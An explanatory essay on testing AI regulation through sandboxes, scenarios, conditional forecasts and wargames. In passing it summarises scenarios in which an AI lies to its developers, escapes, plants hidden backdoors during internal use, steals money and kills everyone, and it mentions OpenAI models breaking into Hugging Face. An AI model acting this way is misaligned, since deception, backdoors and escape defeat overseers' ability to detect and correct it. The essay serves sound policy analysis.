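Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

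The race models support that argument. Anthropic's promise lacked both protections in Han and colleagues' model of commitments: no rival was bound by the same promise, and there was no penalty for breaking it. The withdrawal shows that competition can weaken a voluntary rule even at a company that presents itself as especially careful about safety.

SB 53 may have contributed to Anthropic's decision. Since the law took effect in January 2026, a developer could be fined for breaking an ambitious promise, but the fine is too small to matter much to a company of Anthropic's size, so competition is the more likely reason. Comparing how all the large developers revised their frameworks before and after the law took effect would be a better test of its influence than one company's decision.

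### Sandboxes as trials

Regulatory sandboxes let governments watch companies deal with a rule before their products go on sale. The AI Act originally required every member state to have one by August 2026. Ahern (2025) explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that participation is voluntary and small companies get priority. A company agrees on a plan with the national authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time. For example, a company that makes exam-grading software could find out whether its tests for bias would satisfy the regulator.

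The authority can't relax the Act's requirements, although it will not fine a company that follows its guidance in good faith. A company that completes the sandbox also gets no presumption that its product complies, which it could get by following the official technical standards. Ahern therefore doubts that many companies will want to take part, especially if they worry about confidentiality. National authorities may interpret the Act differently, which could let companies choose the most convenient sandbox.

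The closest precedent is the sandbox for financial technology that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016. Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after they entered, and were 50 percent more likely to raise any at all. Investors may have been reassured that a regulator had examined the product, or that the company now understood the rules. Ahern notes that the evidence is mixed on whether such sandboxes increase competition.

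Comparing companies that join a regulatory sandbox with those that don't is a poor test of its effect, because strong companies are more likely to apply and to get in. Suppose 60 percent of strong companies and 20 percent of weak ones would raise money without the sandbox. If the strong companies join and the weak ones don't, the sandbox will appear to triple the chance of funding even if it has no effect.

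Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing companies that entered early with those that entered later, since the regulator had accepted both groups. But companies may apply when they are ready to launch and looking for money, so their funding could rise after entry even without any effect from entry itself.

A lottery would be more convincing. If 100 companies qualified for 50 places, the authority could draw the participants at random and compare their funding, launch dates and later violations with those of the companies not drawn. This would still measure only the effect of supervision and advice, because companies in an AI Act sandbox face the same requirements as those outside. To test a requirement, governments would have to vary it. For instance, they could ask half of the participants for an outside audit, let the other half assess themselves, and check which group's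 products caused fewer problems.

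## Written scenarios and forecasts

A government can test an audit requirement by assigning it by lottery among a hundred companies, but it can't test a global licensing treaty this way. To think about rules on that scale, researchers write scenarios, which are accounts of possible futures that a government can check its plans against. Herman Kahn, an American strategist at the RAND Corporation, developed the method in the 1950s to think through nuclear war. The oil company Shell later adopted it for business planning, and its planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis caused one.

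### How to build a set of futures

Scenario writers choose the most important uncertainties, combine them, describe a path to each combination worth keeping, and test a policy against every path. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is a well-documented example.

CFG began with 25 uncertainties and kept nine that it considered largely independent of each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG removed combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI does not speed up AI research, which alone removes 128 of the 512. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines, wrote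 them year by year and revised them using comments from 20 experts outside the industry. The work ended in April 2025 with five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG decided not to say how likely any of them was.

CFG left out combinations in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think these combinations unlikely. Anyone who used the set to judge a ban on such models would therefore see too many futures in which a ban looks wise.

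Only one of the nine questions concerns regulation. It asks whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, bind themselves to restrict the most advanced AI development. National laws appear only as events within the stories, and their role varies:

- In "Decentralised mayhem", the law is a late reaction. Hackers use a freely downloadable model for a wave of attacks, and governments then ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By that time the model is all over the internet.
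- In both endings of "Big AI", the law helps to cause the outcome. The United States restricts open models and Europe resists. In one ending Europe has a competitive model of its own and prospers. In the other, "Silicon blackmail", it has none, and American companies pause their services there when Brussels enforces its rules.
- In "Diplomacy", the United States and China stop their companies from releasing more capable models. In one ending, researchers find a way to detect deception by AI, and a licensing treaty follows in 2031. In the other they make little progress, partly because the ban keeps outside researchers away from the models they need to study.

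The licensing treaty appears in the happiest of these endings, but in CFG's story researchers solve the main technical problem before anyone signs it. The story therefore does not support the claim that licensing makes AI safe.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), presents eight futures about power between states. geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development of AGI strengthens the United States while others trail behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

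In "The Corked Bottle", regulation takes the form of a halt that results from the accident. In "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s", a rule would matter mainly by changing how concentrated development is, as American export controls on chips are meant to do. The best downloadable Chinese model is about three months behind the best closed models, which makes events so far look more like "Cold War 2" than "The New '90s".

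### AI 2027 and what has happened since

CFG and RAND each wrote several futures. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a single detailed forecast that splits in two near the end. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

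*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research in 2027. The president considers nationalizing the company but only adds security requirements to a defence contract, and China steals OpenBrain's best model soon afterwards. Later, OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has been lying to them. The story then has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, the government deploys the AI throughout the military, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, the government combines the leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers, who help build an AI that obeys its overseers.

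In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, regulation takes the form of direction by the state, and it is partly responsible for the good outcome. But OpenBrain also goes back to a weaker model, gets more computing power and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read, so readers can't tell which of these changes led to the good outcome. The slowdown ending was also the harder one to write, because the authors were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

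The slowdown also depends on OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its American rivals. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a variant of the story, puts two competitors only one month behind, on the grounds that several companies were close together at the start of 2026. If a slowdown applied only to the leader in that variant, the leader would lose first place within weeks.

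According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen's group published a plan in July 2026 for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Regulation is the main cause of the outcome in this plan, but the plan is a recommendation, while *AI 2027* was meant as a prediction.

That makes *AI 2027* the easiest of the three sets to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. The best checks for 2026 are Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and an MIT Technology Review analysis summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

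| Claim in *AI 2027* | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| Leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion | Todd |
| Stock market rises 30% in 2026 | It did not | Newsroom America |
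| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026 | No such protest took place | Newsroom America |

In November 2026, the *AI 2027* forecast began to look too slow in one important respect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the forecast reaches five months later. They relied on an estimate by the evaluator METR, which was based largely on evidence from Anthropic. Much of that evidence was redacted or based on staff guesses.

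The scenario was less accurate about society, and it largely left out regulation. Its account of 2026 includes export controls and defence contracts but no law on frontier models. In reality, by the end of 2026, California's law had been in force for almost a year and the EU could fine developers.

CFG's stories also have dates. In its "Plateau" scenario, progress stalls by late 2026. In reality, AI had just solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. In "Diplomacy", an AI called Nova escapes from its developer in late 2027 and steals about $140,000. Within weeks, AI safety tops diplomatic agendas and the American president calls for a pause in deployment. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face more than a year before the story's date, and no pause followed. The real incident was less frightening, since no AI was loose and stealing from the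 public, but it is a reason to doubt that warnings automatically lead to strict rules.

Even a good forecast of this kind is unlikely to come true in full. If a forecast has five main steps and each has a 70 percent chance of following from the last, the chance that all five happen is about 17 percent (0.7⁵). A government should therefore not design a rule around a single forecast, however convincing it is.

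### Two rules in four futures

Suppose the United States is choosing between two rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The licensing rule requires a developer to get approval before release, and approval takes four months. The disclosure rule allows release at any time but requires the developer to publish its test results and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The table shows how each rule could fail in three of CFG's futures and in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

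| Future | How licensing fails | How disclosure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised mayhem: hackers strip the safeguards from an open model | The safeguards work when the regulator tests them, so it approves the model | The developer warns everyone, but nobody can recall the model |
| Silicon blackmail: five companies dominate | The giants can afford to wait four months; a newcomer may not survive it | Customers know more about the products but still have no alternative |
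| Diplomacy: Nova escapes | The regulator approves Nova without finding its hidden backdoors | The developer cannot report an escape that it has not noticed |
| *AI 2027*: the race | OpenBrain uses its best model internally and never applies | There is no release, so OpenBrain publishes nothing |

The failures with Nova come almost directly from CFG's story. An American testing body delays the model for months and then approves it, and a non-profit group notices the escape before the developer does. Nova had also planted its backdoors while the company was still using it only internally. Neither rule covers internal use in two of the four futures, which is a good reason to cover it.

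The rules that could close that gap would slow developers by different amounts. A developer could send officials a summary of its internal risks every few months, as California already requires, without slowing down. But in *AI 2027* officials already know about the danger and race anyway, so the summary would change little. Requiring a licence for internal use could stop OpenBrain, but China is only a few months behind, and a four-month wait could let it take the lead. To avoid that, the regulator would have to decide faster, or China would have to accept a similar rule.

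This exercise can improve a rule's design, but it can't show which rule is better, because that depends on how likely each future is. Suppose a licence for internal use does 10 units of good if it catches a dangerous model and 6 units of harm if it only gives away the lead. The licence is worth having if the probability of the first case is above 37.5 percent, since 10 × 0.375 = 6 × 0.625. The answer also depends on what the writers decide will happen. If CFG had let the testers find Nova's backdoors, licensing would look much better.

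### Forecasts that depend on a law

Conditional forecasts give numerical estimates of the step from law to outcome, which scenario writers have to invent. Forecasters estimate the chance of an outcome if a law passes, and again if it does not. Once Congress has voted, only one of the two estimates can be checked. The difference between them can be far from the law's actual effect, even when both forecasts are perfect.

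In a hypothetical set of 1,000 versions of next year, AI turns out to be dangerous in 300 and fairly harmless in 700. A licensing law would cut the chance of a serious incident by a quarter, from 40 to 30 percent in the dangerous versions and from 4 to 3 percent in the harmless ones. Congress is more likely to act when it sees danger, so it passes the law in 80 percent of the dangerous versions and 20 percent of the harmless ones.

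| | Dangerous versions | Harmless versions | Incidents | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law passes | 240 | 140 | 72 + 4 = 76 | 20% |
| Law does not pass | 60 | 560 | 24 + 22 = 46 | 7% |

An accurate forecaster would put the risk at 20 percent with the law and 7 percent without it. The law seems to almost triple the risk, although it reduces the risk in every version of the scenario. The comparison could also make such laws look more effective than they are, for example if only countries with careful developers passed them.

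One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for dangerous and harmless AI. This would reveal the law's true effect if no other factors influenced both the law and the outcome, but many do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that ten yes-or-no factors create 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast but feasible for AI systems. Forecasting every combination would still fail to reveal the true effect if the list left out an important factor.

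AI systems are now about as good as professionals at ordinary forecasting questions. In a summer 2026 tournament, ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Conditional questions are harder for AI systems. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these about a year before the tournament. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI systems can make causal predictions. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to observe the counterfactual directly.

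### How far to trust AI forecasts

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

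Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but it took less than two years. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94 percent by September. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment yet.

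Some forecasts have been accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same group's forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Todd and most of a different panel badly underestimated the FrontierMath score, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on who is forecasting.

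Even specialists change their minds quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By November, he and his colleagues expected AI that could also replace the company's researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A full conditional forecast would also give a date under a particular rule, such as a licence for large training runs.

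An estimate of a law's effect can be right despite errors like these. If forecasters expect a milestone in 2030 without a law and in 2031 with it, and both dates are two years too late, the one-year gap is still right. But the error matters if AI reaches the milestone before the law takes effect. If the law takes effect in 2029 and AI reaches the milestone in 2028, the law causes no delay, and the forecast of a one-year delay was wrong only because progress was faster than expected. Forecasters who have underestimated AI progress are therefore likely to overestimate the effect of a law that takes years to come into force.

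## How a wargame works and how it could compare regimes

In a wargame, people play companies and governments and decide how each reacts to a new law, whereas in a scenario the writer makes all of those decisions. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, trace such games to Prussia in the late 18th century, where they were used to teach military strategy. AI regulation has two features that, they argue, make a problem suited to this method: several parties react to each other, and nobody can list all the possible moves in advance.

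### One turn of a game

Suppose 12 people spend a day playing a game about AI policy in which each turn covers two months. Two of them run the company from the earlier example and have to decide whether to release its new model. A rival team has a similar model.

The facilitator, who runs the game, begins the turn by reading out the public news and giving each team a private card. The company's card describes inconclusive tests of its model's hacking ability. The company's two players discuss in private what they want, and one argues for releasing the model before the rival releases its own.

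Then the teams negotiate. The company proposes that both sides hold back their models for one turn to test them, and the rival agrees. But each team writes its final orders in secret. The company keeps its promise, while the rival releases its model.

The facilitator now adjudicates, which means deciding what the orders cause. The facilitator judges that the release has a one-in-six chance of leading to a serious attack, rolls a die and gets a one. When the next turn starts, the rival has gained customers, a criminal has shut down a hospital's computers, and the government's team has to respond.

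After the last turn, the facilitator reveals the secret moves, and the players discuss which outcomes they found surprising or implausible. Avin and colleagues consider this debrief crucial because it challenges the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

### Formats and adjudication

The shortest format is the decision game, which takes one or two hours. Players read about a situation, say what they would do and explain why, but their choices usually don't change anything. In a tabletop exercise, which a single facilitator can often run, the players' choices do change the situation. A multi-day game can last more than a week and take a year to prepare. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) considers multi-day games the best at representing complex interactions, but they need many experts, facilitators and note-takers.

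A tabletop exercise is probably the best compromise for comparing regimes, because players in a decision game never have to live with a rule's consequences, and few institutions have the resources to repeat a week-long game dozens of times.

Whether an order succeeds can depend on how the game is adjudicated. Suppose a government tries to nationalize the leading company. In the freest games, the facilitator judges whether it can. In a game with fixed rules, the government might need a certain number of points or a lucky roll. Avin and colleagues used dice for research projects, giving a team one die for each unit of staff it assigned. If a project needed at least one six, three dice would give it a 42 percent chance of success and six dice a 67 percent chance.

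In a matrix game, the government's players would argue that the takeover should succeed, and the other teams could argue that it should fail. Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame* explains that this structured argument largely determines the chances of success. Larger games often use a white cell, a group that only adjudicates, partly so that players have less reason to distrust the facilitator.

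### Four purposes

Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarize four purposes that the wargame researcher Elizabeth Bartels distinguished in 2020. Each would lead to a different game about AI licensing:

- To explore a system, experts play out what they think would happen after a licensing law passed, which reveals how they believe the parts of the problem fit together.
- To compare conditions, different groups play the same crisis with and without the law.
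- To find new options, officials look for ways to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally while its application is pending.
- To evaluate actions, judges check whether a regulator's staff handled a simulated emergency as its plan requires.

Of the four types of game, only the type that compares conditions is designed to show how regimes differ. The other three can produce a vivid story about licensing, but that story doesn't show what the same players would have done under another rule.

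Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran such a comparison on a difficult subject in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They had 115 teams, with 580 players in all, act as the cabinet of a fictional country in a crisis with an equally strong nuclear power. They randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own, both, or neither. Teams behaved most dangerously when they were overconfident in their ability to hack the enemy, while fear about their own weakness gave them no immediate reason to strike first with nuclear weapons.

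### A game to compare three regimes

The same method could compare licensing, liability and disclosure. *Regulation crash-test* (Olejniczak, Wolański and Widawski, 2018) has already applied games to policy design. A version for frontier AI could work as follows.

Six teams of two play three AI companies, two governments and a regulator. Companies A and B are based in the first country and company C in the second. The regulator enforces the first country's rules on any company that sells there, so C must either comply or give up that market. Every game starts with the same cash, staff, computing power and test results. In each turn, each company divides ten units of resources among more capable models, safety work and products.

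A computer draws each group's regime at random, and the facilitator opens the sealed envelope containing it only after the players have learned their roles and read about the starting world. This prevents the facilitator from giving a favourite regime to the most cooperative group. Only the rules in the table differ between regimes.

| Regime | Company's duty before release | Company's duty after release | Regulator's job |
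|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Submit tests and wait at least two turns | None beyond the terms of the licence | Approve or refuse the model |
| Liability | None | Pay for harm on a fixed scale | Investigate harm and collect damages |
| Disclosure | Publish test results | Report incidents in the same turn | Check reports and fine false ones |

The game ends at a random point after the seventh turn. If players knew which turn was the last, they could break their promises in that turn without fear of retaliation.

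The researchers should publish their outcome measures before the first game. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report only the one that happened to differ between regimes. Three measures would be enough:

1. The release date. Licensing delays release by two turns under the rules of the game, so researchers should also record when a company first tries to release. An earlier attempt would suggest that players were applying early to make up for the wait.
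2. Safety spending, as a share of each company's resources.
3. Treaties kept. The measure is whether the two governments sign an agreement on AI and still observe it at the end.

All three measures depend heavily on the players' choices. The number of cyberattacks would be a much worse measure. If the rules make a model half as likely to cause an attack once the regulator has checked it, licensing will reduce attacks in the game because the designer assumed it would.

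Two judges score whether each treaty held without knowing the regime, and a third settles disagreements. The judges see only the text of the treaty and a list of later actions that could have broken it, because a full transcript would reveal the regime as soon as a player mentioned a licence.

### What the comparison would cost

Suppose that the governments keep a treaty in 30 percent of games under liability and 60 percent under licensing. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80 percent power. They also want no more than a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The average of the two rates is 45 percent, so the standard formula for the number of games per regime is

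n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent limit and the 80 percent power. Comparing three regimes would require 126 games and, with 12 new players in each game, 1,512 people. It would also involve three comparisons between pairs of regimes, which raises the risk of a false alarm. A simple correction for this increases the number to 57 games per regime, or 171 in all.

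Smaller effects take far more games to detect. To tell 30 percent from 40 percent, researchers would need about 356 games per regime, even without that correction. Measures more detailed than yes or no can require fewer games. If attempted release dates typically vary by four months from game to game, 28 games per regime would be enough to detect an average difference of three months.

Three facilitators took almost four years to run 43 games of Intelligence Rising, the AI strategy game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. At that pace, 126 games would take more than eleven years. Schneider and colleagues could collect more data because each of their games needed only one team.

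Simpler rules also make it easier to run many games. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a game, played by thousands of people, about nuclear conflict among three fictional countries. Every action has a defined cost and effect, and the online version records all moves and messages automatically. A similar platform could make 126 AI policy games affordable, but players could take only the actions its designers had thought of.

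### Playing more than once

Researchers could instead have 42 groups each play under all three regimes. This would reduce the number of players from 1,512 to 504, though each would play for three days instead of one. Researchers could also compare each group's results across regimes, so an unusually cooperative group could not make one regime look better than the others.

But players learn from one game to the next. Suppose groups keep treaties in 30 percent of their first games, 40 percent of their second and 50 percent of their third, whatever the regime. If every group played under disclosure first and licensing last, licensing would appear to raise the rate by 20 percentage points even though it had no effect.

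Varying the order would correct this. Three regimes can come in six orders, so researchers could randomly assign seven groups to each order. Every regime would then come first, second and third 14 times each, and in this example all three would average 40 percent.

Varying the order doesn't remove every effect of earlier games. A group that suffered a disaster under liability might be more careful in its next game under disclosure, while a group coming from licensing might not. Researchers could check for this by comparing only each group's first game, but with 14 such games per regime they could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30 percent against 80 percent. Using new players for every game is therefore better if the researchers can afford it.

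### Objections to wargames

CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), a guide to how professional military wargames fail, examines the elements of a game one by one because each can fail in its own way. For a game about regulation, the most serious problem is that much of the game's theory of cause and effect comes from the facilitator. If the facilitator believes that licensing makes companies careful, games with licensing may have fewer disasters. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising also helped design the game and wrote the paper about it. They acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions and differed over how to decide matters such as whether a government could nationalize a company.

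Letchford and colleagues add that researchers can't repeat a game exactly if people decide the outcomes on the spot. Fixed rules make a game repeatable and let critics see its assumptions, but those assumptions may still be wrong. Designers can test how much an assumption matters by varying it, for example by running some games in which safety work is very effective and others in which it is not. They can also combine games with formal models. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, cites a RAND project that designed a game-theoretic model to find the conditions under which deterrence works in space.

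Players are rarely typical of the people they represent. The organizers of Intelligence Rising found most groups by word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Random assignment keeps this from biasing the comparison, since all three regimes get similar players, but the result may hold only for people like them. Licensing might make policy students cautious without having the same effect on a chief executive with billions of dollars at stake. Researchers could run half the games with former technology managers and half with students, and check whether the regimes differ in the same way for both groups.

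Players don't risk a real company or hospital in a game, so they may take risks they would avoid in real life. Schneider and colleagues reply that hours of group discussion in a detailed setting immerse players far more than a survey does. They cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who recalled that players came to see the game as real or as something that could become real. Researchers could also pay the company teams according to their profits, but players might then pursue the prize more single-mindedly than a real manager would.

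The RAND Corporation's first political wargames, in the 1950s, suggest that immersion could strongly affect players' decisions. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that mathematicians playing one version were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while social scientists playing another held back. The article attributes the difference mainly to the greater realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged their emotions. But the games differed in both design and players, so the players' backgrounds could also explain the result.

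Games can also influence one another. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising regularly exchanged lessons, so an idea from one game could affect how another facilitator ran the next. In the design above, researchers could limit this by having each facilitator run equal numbers of games under each regime and by forbidding rule changes during the study. If some players took part in several games, the analysis would also have to treat those games as related, because even 42 games with the same 12 people would reveal little about anyone else.

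Some wargamers object to running games as experiments. Banks argues in *Wargaming Research* that the experimental approach strips games of most of their unique features and can't explain why some of the most famous wargames produced meaningful results. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They had to give up realism to keep their game simple enough to identify causes.

Researchers could first run a few open games to find out what companies try to do under each regime, then add the most important moves to the rules of the experiment. For example, if several companies in the open games avoided licensing by using their models only internally, the experiment should allow that too.

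### Does role-play predict real decisions?

In 1999 the New Zealand government split most of its electricity generation business into three companies. To predict how they would behave in the new market, executives at Contact Energy, a private competitor, played the companies' managers in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results, which contradicted their beliefs. A manager later said that the simulations had correctly predicted what happened, "as we were to find out to our cost". *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes this case, which is unusually close to a wargame about regulation. But people tend to remember the forecasts that came true, so one story is weak evidence.

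Green therefore tested role-play against other methods. He used real disputes with known outcomes and disguised most of them so that participants would not recognize them. In the role-play of a nurses' strike, for example, each group had two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. The players, most of them students, read their roles and negotiated for up to about an hour. Each group's decision counted as its forecast. Other people read the same material and chose the most likely decision from a list, without role-playing. Green also recruited game theorists by email to do the same.

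In the first experiment, with six disputes, role-play forecasts were right 64 percent of the time, game theorists 37 percent and novices using unaided judgment 28 percent. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped one dispute because its opposing parties never met, and added three others. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts in the combined results.

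| Dispute | Random guess | Novices' unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play by novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
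| Employee challenges her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be one in 256. The most common role-play forecast was right in seven disputes, compared with three for the game theorists. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and professionals had given median accuracy estimates of 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-play.

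Interaction between the players seems to matter. Avin and colleagues cite later work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people forecast poorly when they only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. A policymaker who imagines alone how a developer would react to a licensing law may therefore learn much less than one who negotiates with someone playing the developer.

Critics suggested that the disputes in the first experiment were a poor fit for game theory. Green chose the three new ones to resemble conflicts that game theorists had analysed. The theorists improved to 39 percent, still far below the 63 percent for role-play. Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* that the first study's biases had favoured game theory, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger. But Armstrong was not neutral, because he had developed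 three of the eight disputes for his own research on role-play.

Green also found no evidence that any of the game theorists had built a formal model of a dispute, so the experiments tested their forecasts rather than game theory itself. In the first study, only 21 of the 558 experts he approached took part, and most of those who explained their refusal said they were too busy. The participants were unpaid, and most of their forecasts took less than 40 minutes. The results therefore don't show that carefully built models, such as those of the AI race, would do worse than role-play.

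Eight disputes are also a small sample, and Green can't show that they are typical. For six of them, researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the dispute had ended and they knew the answer. In a real forecast, the correct answer might be missing from the list. Green knew of no comparable tests in 2005 other than his own and Armstrong's, so an independent team should repeat them with unresolved disputes.

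Even if the results hold, they apply to a single, imminent decision. In a game about AI regulation, as in a forecast with many steps, players have to get a series of decisions right. If they were right 62 percent of the time and their errors were independent, they would get three in a row right only 24 percent of the time.

### What a game can reveal

A game is most useful for revealing options. Schelling remarked that nobody, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, other players think of those things and have a reason to try them. A regulator might discover that company C will launch first in the second country and offer its model to customers in the first through a foreign partner. One game is enough to find such a loophole, and officials can often confirm it by rereading the draft law.

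Games also expose misunderstandings. The company's players may believe that publishing their test results protects them from lawsuits, while the government's players never intended that. The two sides can discover in a debrief that they read the same sentence differently, whereas real companies and officials might discover it only after an accident.

A team's discussions can show which pressures drive its choices. If the company's players want to wait but release their model because a rival is one turn behind, a larger fine may do less good than a rule that binds both companies. The Hoover Institution, an American research institute, says that wargames can't predict what will happen in a crisis but can show why an outcome occurred. That is a sensible caution for a game that covers several years, though Green's results suggest that a game can help predict the outcome of a single negotiation.

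We can't learn from a game how fast AI will progress, because its designers set the pace. If six dice give a project a 67 percent chance of success, that number is a rule of the game, not a laboratory measurement. Avin and colleagues assumed rapid progress partly to make the game more dramatic, and they tell players this at every debrief.

Researchers also can't treat the results as real probabilities. If governments keep their treaty in 25 of 42 licensing games, that doesn't mean real governments would have a 60 percent chance of keeping one, because the figure depends on the starting world, the players and the dice. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels advises anyone who wants a numerical answer to use another method. The difference between two regimes' rates is more trustworthy than either rate, because both regimes had the same dice and similar players,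 but its size could still change in a different starting world.

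## What AI wargames have found about government policy

Much of the wargame evidence on AI policy comes from three programmes: Intelligence Rising, RAND's "Day After" exercises and the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise. They can show what people with experience of AI or government did in scenarios where companies raced each other or a model caused a disaster, and what part regulation played. None of the programmes assigned groups at random to licensing, liability or disclosure, so the results can't establish which regime works best.

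### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and companies that compete over advanced AI. A team can take only two policy actions in each turn, so a government that wants to restrict chip exports, respond to a cyberattack and start licensing new models has to put off one until the next turn.

In the game, teams develop AI along a technology tree, a chart showing which earlier advances each new one requires. Teams can also act in secret. If two governments agree to stop work on a dangerous branch of the tree and one carries on secretly, the other may not find out until it has fallen far behind. Some outcomes count as a defeat. Without these loss conditions, players would have little reason to care about anything except getting ahead.

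Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They relied on three facilitators' recollections and had completed forms for only 17 of the games. The facilitators had seen far more games than any player, so they were well placed to notice patterns. But people remember dramatic games better than dull ones, and these facilitators had helped design the game.

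The missing forms also make it impossible to say how common any pattern was. Suppose the forms showed that cooperation needed government action in 13 of the 17 games. With no forms for the other 26, the true figure could be anywhere from 13 of 43 (30 percent) to 39 of 43 (91 percent).

Almost every game included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They knew more about the subject than ordinary volunteers would, but they had probably read many predictions of an AI race and may have acted one out. They had little experience with AI laws, because neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law was in force yet.

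Policy in the games tended to come late and in reaction to events, as that background would suggest. Real governments have done the same, though not always. The EU added duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, but the Commission had proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The limit of two policy actions could explain some of the delay in the game, because a government that uses both on a current crisis has none left for preventing the next one. Facilitators could check this by giving half the groups four actions and comparing when governments in each half first regulate.

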